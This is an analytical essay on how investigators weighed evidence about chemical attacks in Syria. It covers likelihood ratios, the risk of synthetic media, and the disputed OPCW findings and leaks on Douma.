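Neither team's list included a real attack that somebody later embellished, although the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) had seen signs of this. According to its *Third report* (2016), somebody appeared to have placed munition remnants from elsewhere at some of the alleged impact sites, and some footage showed other places, other times or conventional explosions. Generative models make it easier to embellish an attack, so investigators should add this scenario to their lists. Otherwise, they or the public could conclude from one exposed fake that nothing had happened.

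### Grades of confidence

The JIM defined three grades of evidence. "Sufficient" meant credible and reliable enough for a finding, "substantial" meant very solid, and "overwhelming" meant highly convincing. It gave no figures for the grades, and the upper two are hard to tell apart.

In August 2016 the JIM had sufficient information to name the attacker in three of nine cases and was close to having it in three more. It found the information in the other three contradictory or insufficient. It later attributed one of the middle group, the attack on Qmenas, to Syrian forces. In its third and seventh reports, the JIM used only the lowest grade for its attributions, although it also said it was "confident" about Khan Shaykhun and about the mustard attack on Umm Hawsh.

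The IIT applies a single threshold, reasonable grounds, to every part of a finding. This hides large differences in how strong the evidence is for each part. Suppose investigators are 98% sure that a helicopter dropped a cylinder. If it did, they are 85% sure that the helicopter came from a particular airbase, and if it came from there, 85% sure that a particular unit controlled the helicopter. They can then be only about 71% sure of the whole finding. Separate grades for the weapon, the aircraft, the base and the unit would be more informative.

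### Odds and likelihood ratios

Forensic chemists use the likelihood ratio to judge whether two samples share an origin. Investigators can use it in the same way to compare two scenarios:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

The prior odds express how plausible one scenario is compared with the other before the investigator considers the new evidence. They can come from the pattern of earlier attacks. GPPi's *The Logic*, for example, compares the pattern of chlorine attacks with the movements of Syrian military helicopters and ground operations. An investigator who uses this pattern to set the prior odds cannot count it again as evidence.

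If a real attack would certainly produce a piece of evidence, and a forger would produce it one time in 20, the likelihood ratio is 20. The ratio can never be higher than 1 divided by the forger's chance of success, however precise the measurements are.

Weak evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. After the Khan Shaykhun finding, Syria's representative at the UN argued that evidence without a chain of custody was worthless, according to *Syria rejects false charges*. The JIM wrote that the missing custody record reduced the value of the munition remnants. The JIM was right because a gap in custody makes forgery easier, which lowers the ratio, but the ratio reaches 1 only if forgery would have been as likely as a real attack to produce the remnants.

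Investigators may multiply the ratios of separate items only if the items are independent under each hypothesis. That means that if there was a real attack, learning about the video does not change how probable the witness statements are, and that the same holds if somebody staged it. Otherwise they need the second ratio in the light of the first item:

joint ratio = ratio for the video × ratio for the witnesses, given the video

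### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Investigators start at even odds between a real air attack and a staging. They have a video that 80% of real attacks and 4% of stagings would produce, so it is 20 times as likely in a real attack. They also have witness statements that 90% of real attacks and 18% of stagings would produce, so these are 5 times as likely in a real attack. If the video and the statements are independent, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of a real attack, a probability of about 99%.

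Now suppose video models are good enough that 40% of staged attacks would include an equally convincing video. The video's ratio falls to 2 and the odds fall to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

That still assumes that the witnesses are independent of the video. If one group could have produced both, a staging that includes a convincing video will usually include convincing witnesses too, say 72% of the time. The likelihood ratio for the witnesses is then only 1.25, which makes the joint ratio 2.5 and the probability of an attack 71%.

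Finally, the investigators recover a munition whose damage and chemical traces have a ratio of 100, independent of the rest.

| Video and witnesses | Joint ratio | Probability of an attack | With the munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video hard to fake, sources independent | 100 | 99% | 99.99% |
| Video easy to fake, sources independent | 10 | 91% | 99.9% |
| Video easy to fake, one group could produce both | 2.5 | 71% | 99.6% |

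Synthetic video lowers the investigators' confidence by 28 percentage points without the munition, but by less than half a point with it. The munition matters even more to a sceptic who starts at 50 to 1 against an attack. In the last row, the sceptic would be 83% confident with the munition and only about 5% without it.

The munition's ratio can also be too high. At Kafr Zeita, photographs and witnesses connect the cylinder with the valley. If a forger had one chance in 20 of obtaining a cylinder that an aircraft had dropped elsewhere, the ratio could not exceed 20, and the last figure in the table would fall to 98%. That figure would fall further if the photographs were doubtful.

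Sources in real cases often depend on one another. The JIM found that much of its information on craters and munitions came from first responders, medical staff and internationally supported monitoring groups, and that it was hard to find witnesses with no link to them. It therefore looked for circular reporting, in which several sources repeat one original. At Kafr Zeita, 20 people said they had seen or heard a helicopter, but spotters had already warned that one was coming. People who knew about the warning might have assumed any engine they heard was a helicopter, so the 20 accounts are weaker evidence than 20 independent ones.

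### How the same formula can mislead

In a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, *Weighing evidence in an information war*, McKeigue (2019) uses this formula to argue that the attacks on Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun were "managed massacres" of captives, which opposition groups filmed to blame the government. The mathematics is standard, but the conclusion depends on the probabilities put into the formula.

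One observation is the type of rocket found at Ghouta. McKeigue estimates that the chance of the Syrian army choosing it for sarin was below 0.1, because the army had munitions designed for nerve agents. He puts the chance of a group staging an attack choosing it at 0.5, because it resembled a rocket in the government's arsenal. The ratio is therefore at least 5 in favour of staging. But in 2026 OPCW inspectors found undeclared rockets of the Ghouta type in Syria, which makes the first estimate look much too low. If it were also 0.5, the ratio would be 1, and the rocket type would not be evidence for either side.

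McKeigue's case for staging at Khan Shaykhun relies partly on the wind, which supposedly blew from the victims towards the crater, and on a flight path that came no closer than five kilometres to the town. The JIM had already examined both. The wind was below 0.5 metres per second, and wind that light changes direction considerably. A weapons expert concluded that a bomb released at that distance could reach the town, depending on the aircraft's height, speed and path. An American map also showed an aircraft directly overhead. Neither the reported wind direction nor the flight path is very improbable in a real air attack, so neither favours staging by much.

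Rootclaim, a website that calculates probabilities for disputed events, has reached similar conclusions. Its *Who carried out the chemical attack in Ghouta on August 21, 2013?* (2020) gives a 96% probability that an opposition group was responsible, and its *What caused the chemical calamity in Khan Sheikhoun on April 4, 2017?* (2017) calls a deliberate opposition attack "highly likely". Both analyses predate the 2026 discoveries. A few wrong estimates, or several dependent pieces of evidence treated as independent, can produce a precise-looking figure such as 96%.

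The calculation is still useful because, as McKeigue argues, analysts who work through it will see where their assumptions differ. This is true of the rocket evidence. Investigators do not need to publish a final percentage, but they could say roughly how much weight they give each main item and which items might share a source.

### What a forger would need

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from the hardest to forge to the easiest.

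| Evidence | What a forger would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin with the impurities of a state's stockpile | Agent or precursor from that stockpile, or an exact copy | Theft; soil relabelled from another attack |
| Blood drawn in front of inspectors | A nerve agent and people exposed to it | Does not show where the exposure happened; little use for chlorine |
| A recovered munition with impact damage and chemical traces | An aircraft, or a workshop and skilled chemists | Gaps in custody; reuse from another attack |
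| Original documents that agree across several archives | Suitable paper and stamps, and access to every archive | The author may have lied |
| Recordings that outside archives have held since before 2024 | Actors, or laborious visual effects | Staging and false captions |
| Witnesses questioned separately and in person | People who can learn a story and keep to it | Shared loyalties or a common source |
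| Remote interviews, scanned records and orders | Language, voice and image models | Almost no physical trace to test |
| One reposted video or photograph | A generator and a real picture of the place | Compression removes traces of forgery |

Stockpile sarin ranks first because so few people could supply it. For the attacks on Ltamenah, the IIT received no information that anyone else could have made sarin with the same chemical signature, according to al-bab's *Denying the Obvious*. Blood ranks slightly lower because a forger with a little sarin might find volunteers, who McKeigue suggests could take doses low enough to be safe and still test positive. Laboratories could test this by reporting how much sarin had attached to the blood proteins, since a slight exposure would not explain a severe poisoning.

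The order would change with the circumstances. A munition that local people hand over a year later may be weaker evidence than testimony that investigators took from ten witnesses the next day. Automated detectors would not raise the reposted video's ranking, because they miss most fakes after compression.

The evidence at the top of the table mostly identifies the weapon and its origin. Investigators rely more on witnesses, radio recordings and documents to identify the airbase, the unit and the commander, so synthetic evidence threatens these last steps of an attribution more than the first.

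### Findings that would be harder to reach today

The age of the Syrian footage protects the findings about attacks from 2014 to 2018. But if a similar attack happened now and a government refused access, some of the same conclusions would be much harder to reach.

The FFM's 2014 finding on chlorine in Talmenes, Al-Tamanah and Kafr Zeita would probably be the hardest to reach today. The mission based its high confidence on descriptions of the gas, the patients' symptoms and their response to treatment. A forger could now fake all of this in remote interviews and scanned records. The evidence was also weaker at the time than the FFM's wording suggested. The JIM could neither confirm nor exclude a chemical attack on Al-Tamanah on 29 and 30 April 2014. Some witnesses described people affected by chlorine, others said the air strikes had involved no chemicals, and experts thought the weapons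 were conventional.

The JIM's finding on Sarmin, where an attack in March 2015 killed a family of six, would come next. Investigators never reached the house and relied on witnesses, videos from inside, and experts who concluded that a device had fallen through the ventilation shaft. Separate information about helicopter flights supported this. Without dated footage, investigators would now need pieces of the device and ideally measurements of the shaft.

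If images and videos could be convincingly faked, the hospital blood samples from Khan Shaykhun and the match with Syria's stockpile would be as strong as before. The conclusion that an aircraft dropped the sarin would be more vulnerable, because somebody had filled the crater with concrete and the experts worked from photographs, videos and satellite images. To replace that evidence, investigators would need a munition with a reliable chain of custody, or flight data from several governments.

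Kafr Zeita would be easier than Sarmin, because the cylinder reached the OPCW.

### When nobody could look for staging

The IIT reports that it found no evidence of staging at Kafr Zeita. Critics can answer that the team never visited the town, so it could hardly have found any. The likelihood ratio shows how much force this has. If investigators would have detected a staging with probability d, and a real attack would leave no signs of one, then finding nothing has this ratio in favour of a real attack:

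ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − d)

If investigators had a 10% chance of detecting a staged attack, finding no sign of staging gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 against it, which is almost worthless. The ratio is 2 at a 50% chance and 10 at 90%. *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework* (McNaught, 2011) reports that models of deception perform better when they include such negative evidence. Investigators should therefore not ignore it, but they should estimate their chance of detecting staging before they rely on it.

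At Kafr Zeita, d was probably modest. Assad's government had a strong motive to publish any proof of staging, so its failure to give the IIT concrete information is some evidence against staging. But the government never answered the IIT's 2024 request, so its silence is weaker evidence than a failed search would be. Silence from the new authorities is weaker evidence still, since some of them belonged to groups that proof of staging would embarrass.

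Investigators can raise d by working out in advance what evidence a staging would leave. *Midway Revisited*, a paper on detecting military deception, recommends identifying the evidence that a deceiver must hide and then looking for it. For a planted cylinder, this evidence might be a workshop, a purchase, a vehicle or messages between the participants. The IIT's physical evidence against staging does not depend on such a search, so it is much more important than the absence of incriminating messages.

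### Whether investigators favour the expected answer

All five of the IIT's reports name a perpetrator. This could happen without bias, because the team chooses cases partly by how much information is already available and how reliable it appears. However, outsiders cannot see how often the team investigated a case and failed to reach a finding. The team also cites its own earlier attributions when it interprets a cylinder's missing valve cap or detached cradle, so a mistake in one report could influence the next.

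Critics have a better argument about how the JIM handled inconsistent hospital records from Khan Shaykhun. Medical records for 247 patients included 57 whose admission times the JIM considered earlier than the attack. The JIM did not investigate these discrepancies, and said it could not tell whether they came from staging or from poor record-keeping in chaotic conditions. Some of the times, such as 06:40, fall within the half-hour in which the JIM placed the release, but others, such as 06:00, are earlier. The JIM could have compared the hospitals' records for that morning with those from other busy days to see how often staff wrote down the wrong time. It was probably right that the discrepancies did not overturn the blood and sarin evidence, but it should have checked their cause.

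Scenario testing is supposed to reduce such bias. Intelligence services use a similar technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts rate each item of evidence against every hypothesis. Dhami (2019) tested it with 50 intelligence analysts and found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias. Listing scenarios therefore doesn't guarantee less bias, particularly if investigators write the list after reading the FFM's conclusions.

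The JIM's results are more reassuring than its method. It started from FFM findings that toxic chemicals had been used or likely used, but it named no attacker in five of its first nine cases. It also blamed the government for some attacks and ISIS for others. The IIT could offer similar reassurance by publishing a short account of each case it dropped. Before completing a report, it could also have a separate group argue as strongly as possible that the attack was staged.

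### Whether "reasonable grounds" is enough

States may use a finding to justify sanctions or even force, so critics argue that it should meet a higher standard than reasonable grounds. International courts do require more. In a Lund University thesis, Bills shows that the International Court of Justice has required "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" evidence for grave allegations, but only "sufficient" evidence in other cases.

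The right threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose that punishing an innocent state would do harm F, and letting a guilty one go unpunished would do harm M. Punishment then does less expected harm than inaction only if the probability of guilt is above this threshold:

threshold = F ÷ (F + M)

If punishing an innocent state is as bad as failing to punish a guilty one, punishment is justified when the probability of guilt exceeds 50%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95%. Suspending a state's vote in the OPCW is reversible, as Syria's case shows, so a moderate threshold is defensible. Missile strikes need a higher threshold because the deaths they cause are irreversible.

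No single standard suits both decisions, and raising the IIT's standard would leave member states without findings they could reasonably use for milder measures. Criminal cases already have a separate safeguard. In *Statement by Mr. Robert Petit*, the head of the IIIM explains that the IIIM's case files draw on the IIT's work but must meet the higher standards of international criminal law.

A higher standard would not necessarily have prevented military action. As al-bab recounts, the White House said on 13 April 2018 that it had assessed "with confidence" that Syria had used chemical weapons in Douma, and mentioned information pointing to sarin as well as chlorine. The United States, Britain and France attacked the next day, before the FFM had reported anything about Douma. The OPCW later found no nerve agent there. A government that intends to use force should show how it tested alternative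 explanations, at least as openly as the IIT does, and should state separately how confident it is about the attack, the agent and the attacker.

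## The dispute over Douma

American, British and French missiles hit Syria on 14 April 2018, a week after the attack on Douma and a week before OPCW inspectors first reached the scene. The inspectors' reports later supported the main allegation, that somebody had used chlorine as a weapon. But two people who had worked on the investigation disputed the findings, and internal documents leaked.

### The attack and the delayed inspection

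In early April 2018, Douma, about 10 kilometres north-east of Damascus, was the last town in eastern Ghouta that the armed opposition still held. Surrender talks between Russian mediators and Jaysh al-Islam, the Islamist group in control, broke down on 6 April, and heavy air strikes resumed the same day. On the evening of 7 April, reports of a chemical attack spread on social media. Videos showed bodies, many of them children's, in a block of flats with a yellow cylinder on its roof terrace. Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019) reports at least 34 bodies in this footage. A second cylinder lay on a bed in another building. Footage from a nearby hospital showed people hosing down children. Jaysh al-Islam agreed to surrender the next morning.

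The Syrian government denied the attack and on 10 April asked the OPCW to send its Fact-Finding Mission. According to a draft of the mission's first report that later leaked, OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), the full team was in Damascus by 15 April, but Syrian and Russian officials warned of mines and sleeper cells, and the UN's security department agreed. When UN security staff visited the first building on 18 April, they were attacked with small arms and a hand grenade. The inspectors reached that building, which the OPCW calls Location 2, on 21 April and the second, Location 4, on 25 April.

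The delay left the scene under the control of the accused government and its ally for almost two weeks. It is not evidence of a cover-up, since the UN agreed with the security assessment. Photographs show somebody rotated the cylinder on the terrace during the delay and removed most of its steel cradle. In one ground-floor flat, where videos had shown several bodies, somebody had rehung and locked the front door. Syrian officials told the inspectors that they could not force entry.

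### What the successive reports concluded

The OPCW's wording changed from one document to the next.

| Document | What it concludes about the chemical | What it concludes about the cylinders |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked "redacted" draft, June 2018 | Chlorine or another reactive chlorine compound | Likely source |
| Interim report, July 2018 | Chlorinated organic compounds, significance still under study; no nerve agent | No conclusion yet |
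| Final FFM report, March 2019 | Reactive chlorine, likely chlorine gas | Possible source |
| Third IIT report, January 2023 | Chlorine gas | Source, dropped from at least one helicopter |

The final FFM report's term "reactive chlorine" covers both chlorine gas and the active ingredient of bleach, so the report did not entirely rule out a staged scene. Russia rejected the report and said the White Helmets, the volunteer rescuers of the Syria Civil Defence, had staged the attack, according to The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma* (2019).

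The first leak was an engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. The Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, made up mostly of British academics and including McKeigue, published it in May 2019. In November and December, WikiLeaks published emails and drafts of the interim report. Much of this material concerned the complaints of another inspector, Brendan Whelan, whom the press at first called "Alex".

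### How the cylinders reached the two buildings

Henderson found a "higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed" than that they had fallen from aircraft. At Location 2, the cylinder lay with its nose in a 66 by 50 centimetre hole in the terrace floor. Henderson calculated that a cylinder dropped from 500 metres or more would have gone through completely. He thought the hole looked as if a mortar bomb or rocket had made it, and noted similar holes in roofs nearby. He concluded that somebody had probably put the cylinder into an existing hole.

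The IIT's third report, OPCW (2023), replies that Henderson gave no reason for assuming a minimum of 500 metres. Without air resistance, an object that falls 500 metres lands at about 99 metres per second. The IIT's ballistics expert reproduced the crater at 55 metres per second, which corresponds to a drop of about 175 metres. Henderson's calculation therefore rules out a high drop but not a low one. All three experts the FFM had consulted thought the cylinder had made the hole. The IIT also saw no fragment marks low on the terrace walls, where an exploding shell should have left some. It cites the steel bars in the concrete, which bend into the building, but a shell bursting on the terrace could have bent them the same way.

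This makes the helicopter's height crucial. Russia argues that Syrian helicopters did not fly below 2,000 metres over towns, because fighters could shoot them down. The IIT answers that the attack took place after sunset, that an anti-aircraft system Jaysh al-Islam had captured was no longer in use, and that the helicopter could fly below 1,000 metres. These points don't prove that a crew flew that low, and there was still twilight at 19:10, the start of the IIT's time window. At Location 2 the cylinder may have hit a wall first and lost speed, so it could have fallen from higher. The cylinder at Location 4 broke through the roof without making a hole in the bedroom floor. One of the FFM's experts calculated that it would have damaged the floor at 125 metres per second, so it either fell from less than about 1,000 metres or did not fall from an aircraft.

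Henderson had two further objections about Location 4. He could not see how the deformed cylinder could have passed through the roof with its valve intact, or how it could then have ended up on the bed. The hole is 166 centimetres long, and the IIT estimates that the cylinder and cradle originally measured 167.5 centimetres. But the impact bent the fins and tore the tail of the cradle, which shortened them to about 150 centimetres. This answers the first objection, though the fit is tight.

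The position of the cylinder found on the bed is harder to explain. The bed stood diagonally across the room from the hole, and the cylinder pointed the opposite way from its direction on impact. The IIT's expert thinks that it turned as it fell through the hole, bounced off the floor and turned again. A damaged shower unit and a wardrobe damaged only at the top fit that path, but the IIT published only a sketch of the bounce. The report's comment that the bed is "as unlikely as any other location" in the room does not help investigators judge whether that position is likelier after a fall or after staging. A person arranging the scene would probably have left the cylinder under the hole, so its odd position hardly favours Henderson's account.

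The roof at Location 4 is the best evidence against placement by hand. The hole is long, as it would be if a cylinder had landed on its side, and one side of the cylinder is flattened. The cylinder would have had to hit the roof at 50 metres per second or more to break through. If dropped from the only higher building nearby, which rises at most 16 metres above the roof, it would have hit at about 18 metres per second. The IIT commissioned trials in which a replica dropped from 16 metres did not break through a copy of the roof. Anyone staging the scene would therefore have needed a hole of the right shape and a cylinder with matching damage.

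The IIT's almost 80,000 simulated trajectories are weaker evidence than their number suggests. With the same height, speed and rotation, changing the cylinder's angle at release from 101° to 105° turned a flat landing into a nose-first one. This explains how one helicopter could have caused the different damage at the two buildings, but a model that sensitive can also fit many different scenes. The IIT also assumed in its simulations that the cylinders made the holes, which Henderson disputed.

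The IIT also considers it implausible that anyone carried the cylinders upstairs, because each weighed 297 kilograms with its cradle. That is the weight of a full cylinder. If these held 160 kilograms of chlorine, like the similar one at Kafr Zeita, each would have weighed about 137 kilograms empty, including the cradle, and a few people could have carried it. However, anyone who brought them empty would have had to create the traces of chlorine in some other way.

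### Chlorine gas or bleach

Whelan protested in June 2018 that the redacted draft referred to "high levels" of chlorinated compounds, although most were present only in parts per billion and bleach could have produced them. The phrase did not appear in the published interim report, but the OPCW has not answered his point about quantities. The IIT's chapter on chemistry gives no concentrations.

The IIT relies on which compounds the laboratories found and where. Concrete, wood and fabric can contain phenols, which take up chlorine atoms one at a time. Bleach can add three, producing trichlorophenol. According to the IIT's chemist, adding a fourth, which produces tetrachlorophenol, requires concentrated chlorine gas. Laboratories found tetrachlorophenol in the concrete under the Location 2 cylinder and in a pillow cover and wall paint at Location 4. Tetrachlorophenol also contaminates an old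 wood preservative, but the samples did not contain the preservative's main ingredient.

Laboratories found a second marker in conifer wood from the bed at Location 4 and from the support of a water tank in the basement of Location 2. The wood contained both trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride, which forms when chlorine reacts with a compound in resin. Chlorine gas is the only single chemical known to produce both. To imitate this, someone would have had to treat the wood with bleach and hydrochloric acid in separate steps, rinsing in between, and to know about a combination of markers that chemists had not yet described in the literature.

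The laboratory evidence has weaknesses that the IIT's conclusions do not emphasize. A third party collected the piece of concrete from Location 2 that contained tetrachlorophenol on 8 April. A designated laboratory received it on 24 July, so the IIT had to reconstruct its custody. The pillow cover and paint are better evidence because the FFM collected them itself.

The results table in the leaked draft also shows that the two designated laboratories often reported different compounds from the same sample:

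| Sample | First laboratory | Second laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete from the crater's edge, Location 2 | Trichlorophenol | Explosive residue only |
| Wood from the water-tank support, Location 2 | Chlorinated acids | Bornyl chloride, trichlorophenol |
| Pillow cover, Location 4 | Trichlorophenol, tetrachlorophenol | Explosive residue only |
| Wood from under the cylinder, Location 4 | Bornyl chloride | Bornyl chloride, trichlorophenol |

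The laboratories most likely got different results because they used different methods and looked for different things. These chlorine markers are not on the Convention's lists of controlled chemicals. Still, when only one laboratory detects a marker, investigators lose much of the protection a second laboratory should provide.

A later experiment gave some further support. One laboratory exposed pieces of the wood to chlorine again to see how much more they could react. Trichlorophenol rose fivefold in the pieces that had originally been most exposed and a hundredfold in the least exposed. The most exposed pieces came from floor level and the others from about two metres up, as expected with a gas heavier than air. However, the IIT cites only one control sample from the surroundings, concrete from the street 20 metres away. Wood and fabric from a similar flat elsewhere in Douma would have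 been better controls.

Both accused governments have since conceded much of this. Russia wrote in May 2019 that it did not contest that the cylinders may have contained chlorine, and in 2021 Syria called them "two chlorine cylinders". The more serious alternative is now that somebody carried a full cylinder to the roof and opened or broke it there. As at Kafr Zeita, chemical analysis cannot rule this out. The weight of a full cylinder does matter in this scenario, because somebody would have had to carry it.

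The nose of the cylinder at Location 2 looks white in a video taken about an hour after the attack and yellow in photographs from the next day. The IIT interprets the white as frost, which forms when a liquefied gas escapes quickly and cools the metal. If that is right, the cylinder emptied where it lay, shortly before the video was taken.

### How 43 people died

The IIT attributes 43 deaths at Location 2 to chlorine: 7 men, 17 women, 9 boys and 10 girls. No pathologist is known to have examined any of the bodies for investigators.

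In June 2018 FFM staff consulted toxicologists about the videos and witness accounts. According to an inspector's email reproduced in Intel Today's *Douma Attack* (2019), three toxicologists with expertise in chemical warfare agents strongly supported the view that the symptoms did not fit chlorine. The leaked minutes record the same opinion. People notice chlorine at low concentrations and usually run from it, and the fluid it causes in the lungs normally takes hours to develop. But in Douma people seemed to have collapsed in groups close to safety, with foam at their mouths. Whelan says that the final report left out this consultation.

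Al-Bab's *Douma investigation* gives reasons to discount the toxicologists' opinion. The meeting lasted only about an hour, part of which was spent discussing whether to exhume the bodies, and the experts had not received all the available information. Nobody drafted minutes until 20 August. These are good reasons to give the opinion less weight, but the FFM should have reported the consultation and its limitations. In its final report, the FFM was cautious about the medical evidence, writing that it could not link the symptoms to a specific chemical without samples or autopsy records from the dead.

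The IIT was more definite. It used two computer models of how chlorine would have spread through the building from the cylinder on the terrace. People on the third floor could almost certainly no longer escape after 20 seconds, nor people on the second after 60. Within three minutes the concentration on every floor would have been lethal, at 1,000 parts per million or more. The IIT says that people die within minutes at concentrations above 400 parts per million. Because chlorine sinks, residents had learned to climb to higher floors in a chemical attack, so some of them probably climbed towards the cylinder. UN News' *'Reasonable grounds' to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* reports that Director-General Fernando Arias told the Security Council that both the basement and the upper floors "were lethal places to stay".

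This is a convincing explanation of why people did not get out. But the models assume that the cylinder emptied quickly into the building, so they show only that chlorine could have killed people this fast.

The IIT lists constricted pupils among the signs visible in the videos but does not explain them, although they are typical of nerve agents rather than chlorine. It attributes contorted limbs and incontinence to seizures from lack of oxygen. Laboratories found no trace of nerve agent in environmental samples, survivors' blood or a victim's clothing, so chlorine is a much better explanation than sarin. The IIT's toxicologist worked from the anonymised accounts of 55 people but had also read the FFM's report, as at Kafr Zeita. In the main text of its report, the IIT answers Henderson in detail but does not mention the toxicologists of June 2018.

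Some critics suggest that the victims died elsewhere and were moved to Location 2. The IIT saw no wounds in the verified footage. It noted full rigor mortis in bodies carried out in the early hours of 8 April, and inferred that the victims had died no more than 9 to 16 hours before. This excludes bodies stored for days, but not people who had suffocated in a shelter elsewhere that afternoon, when dozens of air strikes hit the town. The OPCW told Syria that it was considering an exhumation and began preparations, but no exhumation took place.

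### The hospital video and the witnesses

The hospital, about 200 metres from Location 2, was in a basement connected to tunnels. Russia and Syria said that the people in the video were acting or had been frightened by a false alarm. In late April 2018 Russia brought witnesses to The Hague, including an 11-year-old boy from the video, who denied there had been a chemical attack. In February 2019 Riam Dalati, a BBC producer, wrote that he could prove the hospital scene was staged, but added that the attack itself had happened.

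By June 2018 the FFM had interviewed 34 people, 13 in Damascus and 21 in a neighbouring country. The leaked draft describes "two broad and distinct narratives", one from each group. *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, by the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, objects that the final report merged the testimony into a single account without analysing gaps and discrepancies. A split between witnesses under government control and witnesses in exile is itself a finding, and a final report should tell readers how large it was.

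The two groups are not necessarily equally believable. The IIT received reliable indications that medical staff and rescuers had faced threats and coercion. In early 2025, after Assad fell, medical staff from Douma told the news agency AFP that his security services had pressured them into giving false testimony. The exiles had their own bias, since many had left with the defeated side.

The hospital video could also show real patients who had not been exposed to gas. Medical staff told the IIT that more than 100 people came to the hospital, most with mild symptoms, and the IIT's toxicologist accepted that dust from the bombing may have caused some of the mild cases. Staff who had just heard about a gas attack might well have hosed down anyone who was coughing. The video is therefore poor evidence of chlorine. Even if parts of it were staged, investigators would learn little from that about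 the deaths at Location 2, and the IIT's conclusion does not depend on the video.

### From the cylinders to the Syrian air force

The IIT had better flight data for Douma than for Kafr Zeita. Observers recorded no helicopters over Douma between 17:40 and 19:04. At least 11 Mi-8/17s then circled over the town before 20:00, five of them between 19:10 and 19:38. Five had taken off from Dumayr airbase, 32 kilometres away, between 19:00 and 19:23, and the flight takes 8 to 15 minutes. Of the seven airbases within range, only Dumayr was active at the time. Anyone who staged the attack would have needed luck or very good information to match this timing.

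The last step, linking the helicopters to the Syrian air force, is weaker, as at Kafr Zeita, because Russia flew the same model and also had forces at Dumayr. The IIT reports no "conclusive information" that anyone other than the Syrian air force operated the helicopters over Douma, so it may have received inconclusive information. The IIT based this link partly on earlier chlorine attacks it had attributed to Syrian crews, and on evidence that seven helicopters at Dumayr were assigned to the Tiger Forces.

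The IIT set aside some of the more dramatic evidence. At least two sources said that officers at Dumayr had discussed chlorine munitions that evening and that the Tiger Forces' commander had asked for them, but the team could not sufficiently corroborate this. It also had a supposed transcript of a radio call with a helicopter, call sign "Dika 427", but the time of the call did not match the attack.

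### The quarrel inside the OPCW

Members of the team that had gone to Syria wrote the first draft of the interim report. Al-Bab's *The leaked OPCW email* (2019) cites the journalist Jonathan Steele as saying that this draft was 105 pages long. Managers then produced the shorter, redacted version. On 22 June 2018 Whelan wrote to Robert Fairweather, the Director-General's chief of cabinet, that this version misrepresented the facts by omitting some of them, and that no other team member who had deployed to Douma had seen it.

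Some accounts of his complaint were exaggerated. WikiLeaks wrote that he had protested "intentional bias", but Al-Bab's *Douma whistleblower and long wait leaked documents* (2019) shows that the phrase in the email was "unintended bias". Steele reported a claim that the first draft had described a "non chemical-related event", but Al-Bab's *Revealed* shows that it had not.

Whelan's protest partly succeeded. The report of 6 July 2018 omitted the claim that chlorine had probably come from the cylinders, and the OPCW says Whelan agreed to the report in writing. But the report also omitted the first draft's detailed discussion of the symptoms and the cylinders. The dispute then moved to the final report. In *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled*, the Working Group alleges that the OPCW excluded everyone who had deployed to Douma from the later work. According to the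 United Nations record, Henderson told Security Council members in January 2020 that by July 2018 the team had had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had occurred.

The OPCW gave its side in its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which calls Henderson "Inspector A" and Whelan "Inspector B". Outside investigators interviewed 29 people and found that Henderson was not a member of the FFM and had played a minor supporting role, and that Whelan had never left the command post in Damascus because he lacked the training for field work. The FFM did most of its analysis and consulted its three engineering experts in the seven months after Whelan's employment ended in August 2018. Henderson had given university professors a USB drive with highly protected files, after telling them that the OPCW had officially engaged them. The investigators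 found too little evidence to say that either man had sent the assessment to the website, and neither man cooperated with the inquiry.

Arias said that the two men were "not whistle-blowers" but "individuals who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", according to the Daily Herald (2020). The inquiry could not support the claim about evidence, because it examined how the men had handled confidential information, not whether Henderson's calculations were right. *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020) makes the same objection. Whether Henderson was formally a member of the team also has no bearing on his calculations. It is relevant, however, that neither man had seen all the later evidence.

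In another leaked email, which looked worse, Sébastien Braha, by then the chief of cabinet, told staff to "remove all traces" of Henderson's assessment from the OPCW's document registry, according to Eurasia Review's *Wikileaks Leaks Info On OPCW 'Dissenting' Report About Syrian Chemical Attack*. Arias had explained in May 2019 that the paper pointed towards attribution, which lay outside the FFM's mandate, and that the OPCW had advised Henderson to give it to the IIT. But the FFM had asked three experts about the same cylinders and described their conclusions in its report. Henderson dated his paper 27 February 2019, two days before that report came out, so the FFM could reasonably have said that the paper arrived too late, but it had much less reason to have the paper deleted from the registry.

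Syria sent its own questions about the inquiry in April 2020 and asked for public answers on the OPCW's website. In 2021 the Berlin Group 21, whose founders include the OPCW's first Director-General José Bustani and the former UN official Hans von Sponeck, supported the inspectors. It asked Arias to let everyone who had worked on the investigation present their concerns in a transparent and neutral setting.

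The OPCW did not hold such a hearing, but the IIT answered Henderson's main arguments in 2023, almost four years after his assessment leaked. By then many people had concluded that the OPCW had no answer. The reports by the FFM's three experts remain confidential, so readers can compare Henderson's full assessment only with summaries of the work that contradicts it.

### The loss of the cylinders and access to Douma

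The FFM left the cylinders in Syria. In May 2018 the government said it had moved them to a secure place for its own investigation, and in November 2020 an OPCW team photographed them. In July 2021 Syria reported that an air strike on a site called Al-Nasiriyah 1 had destroyed them on 8 June. It never shared the results of its investigation.

Unlike at Kafr Zeita, the IIT therefore could not test the cylinders themselves. It had the FFM's measurements and photographs and some loose parts, such as a domed steel plate that resembles plates from Saraqib and Ltamenah. Both sides lost evidence when the cylinders were lost. If the cylinders had never fallen from an aircraft, they were the best evidence Syria had, and the government had three years to invite independent engineers to examine them. Its failure to do so counts modestly against the staging claim.

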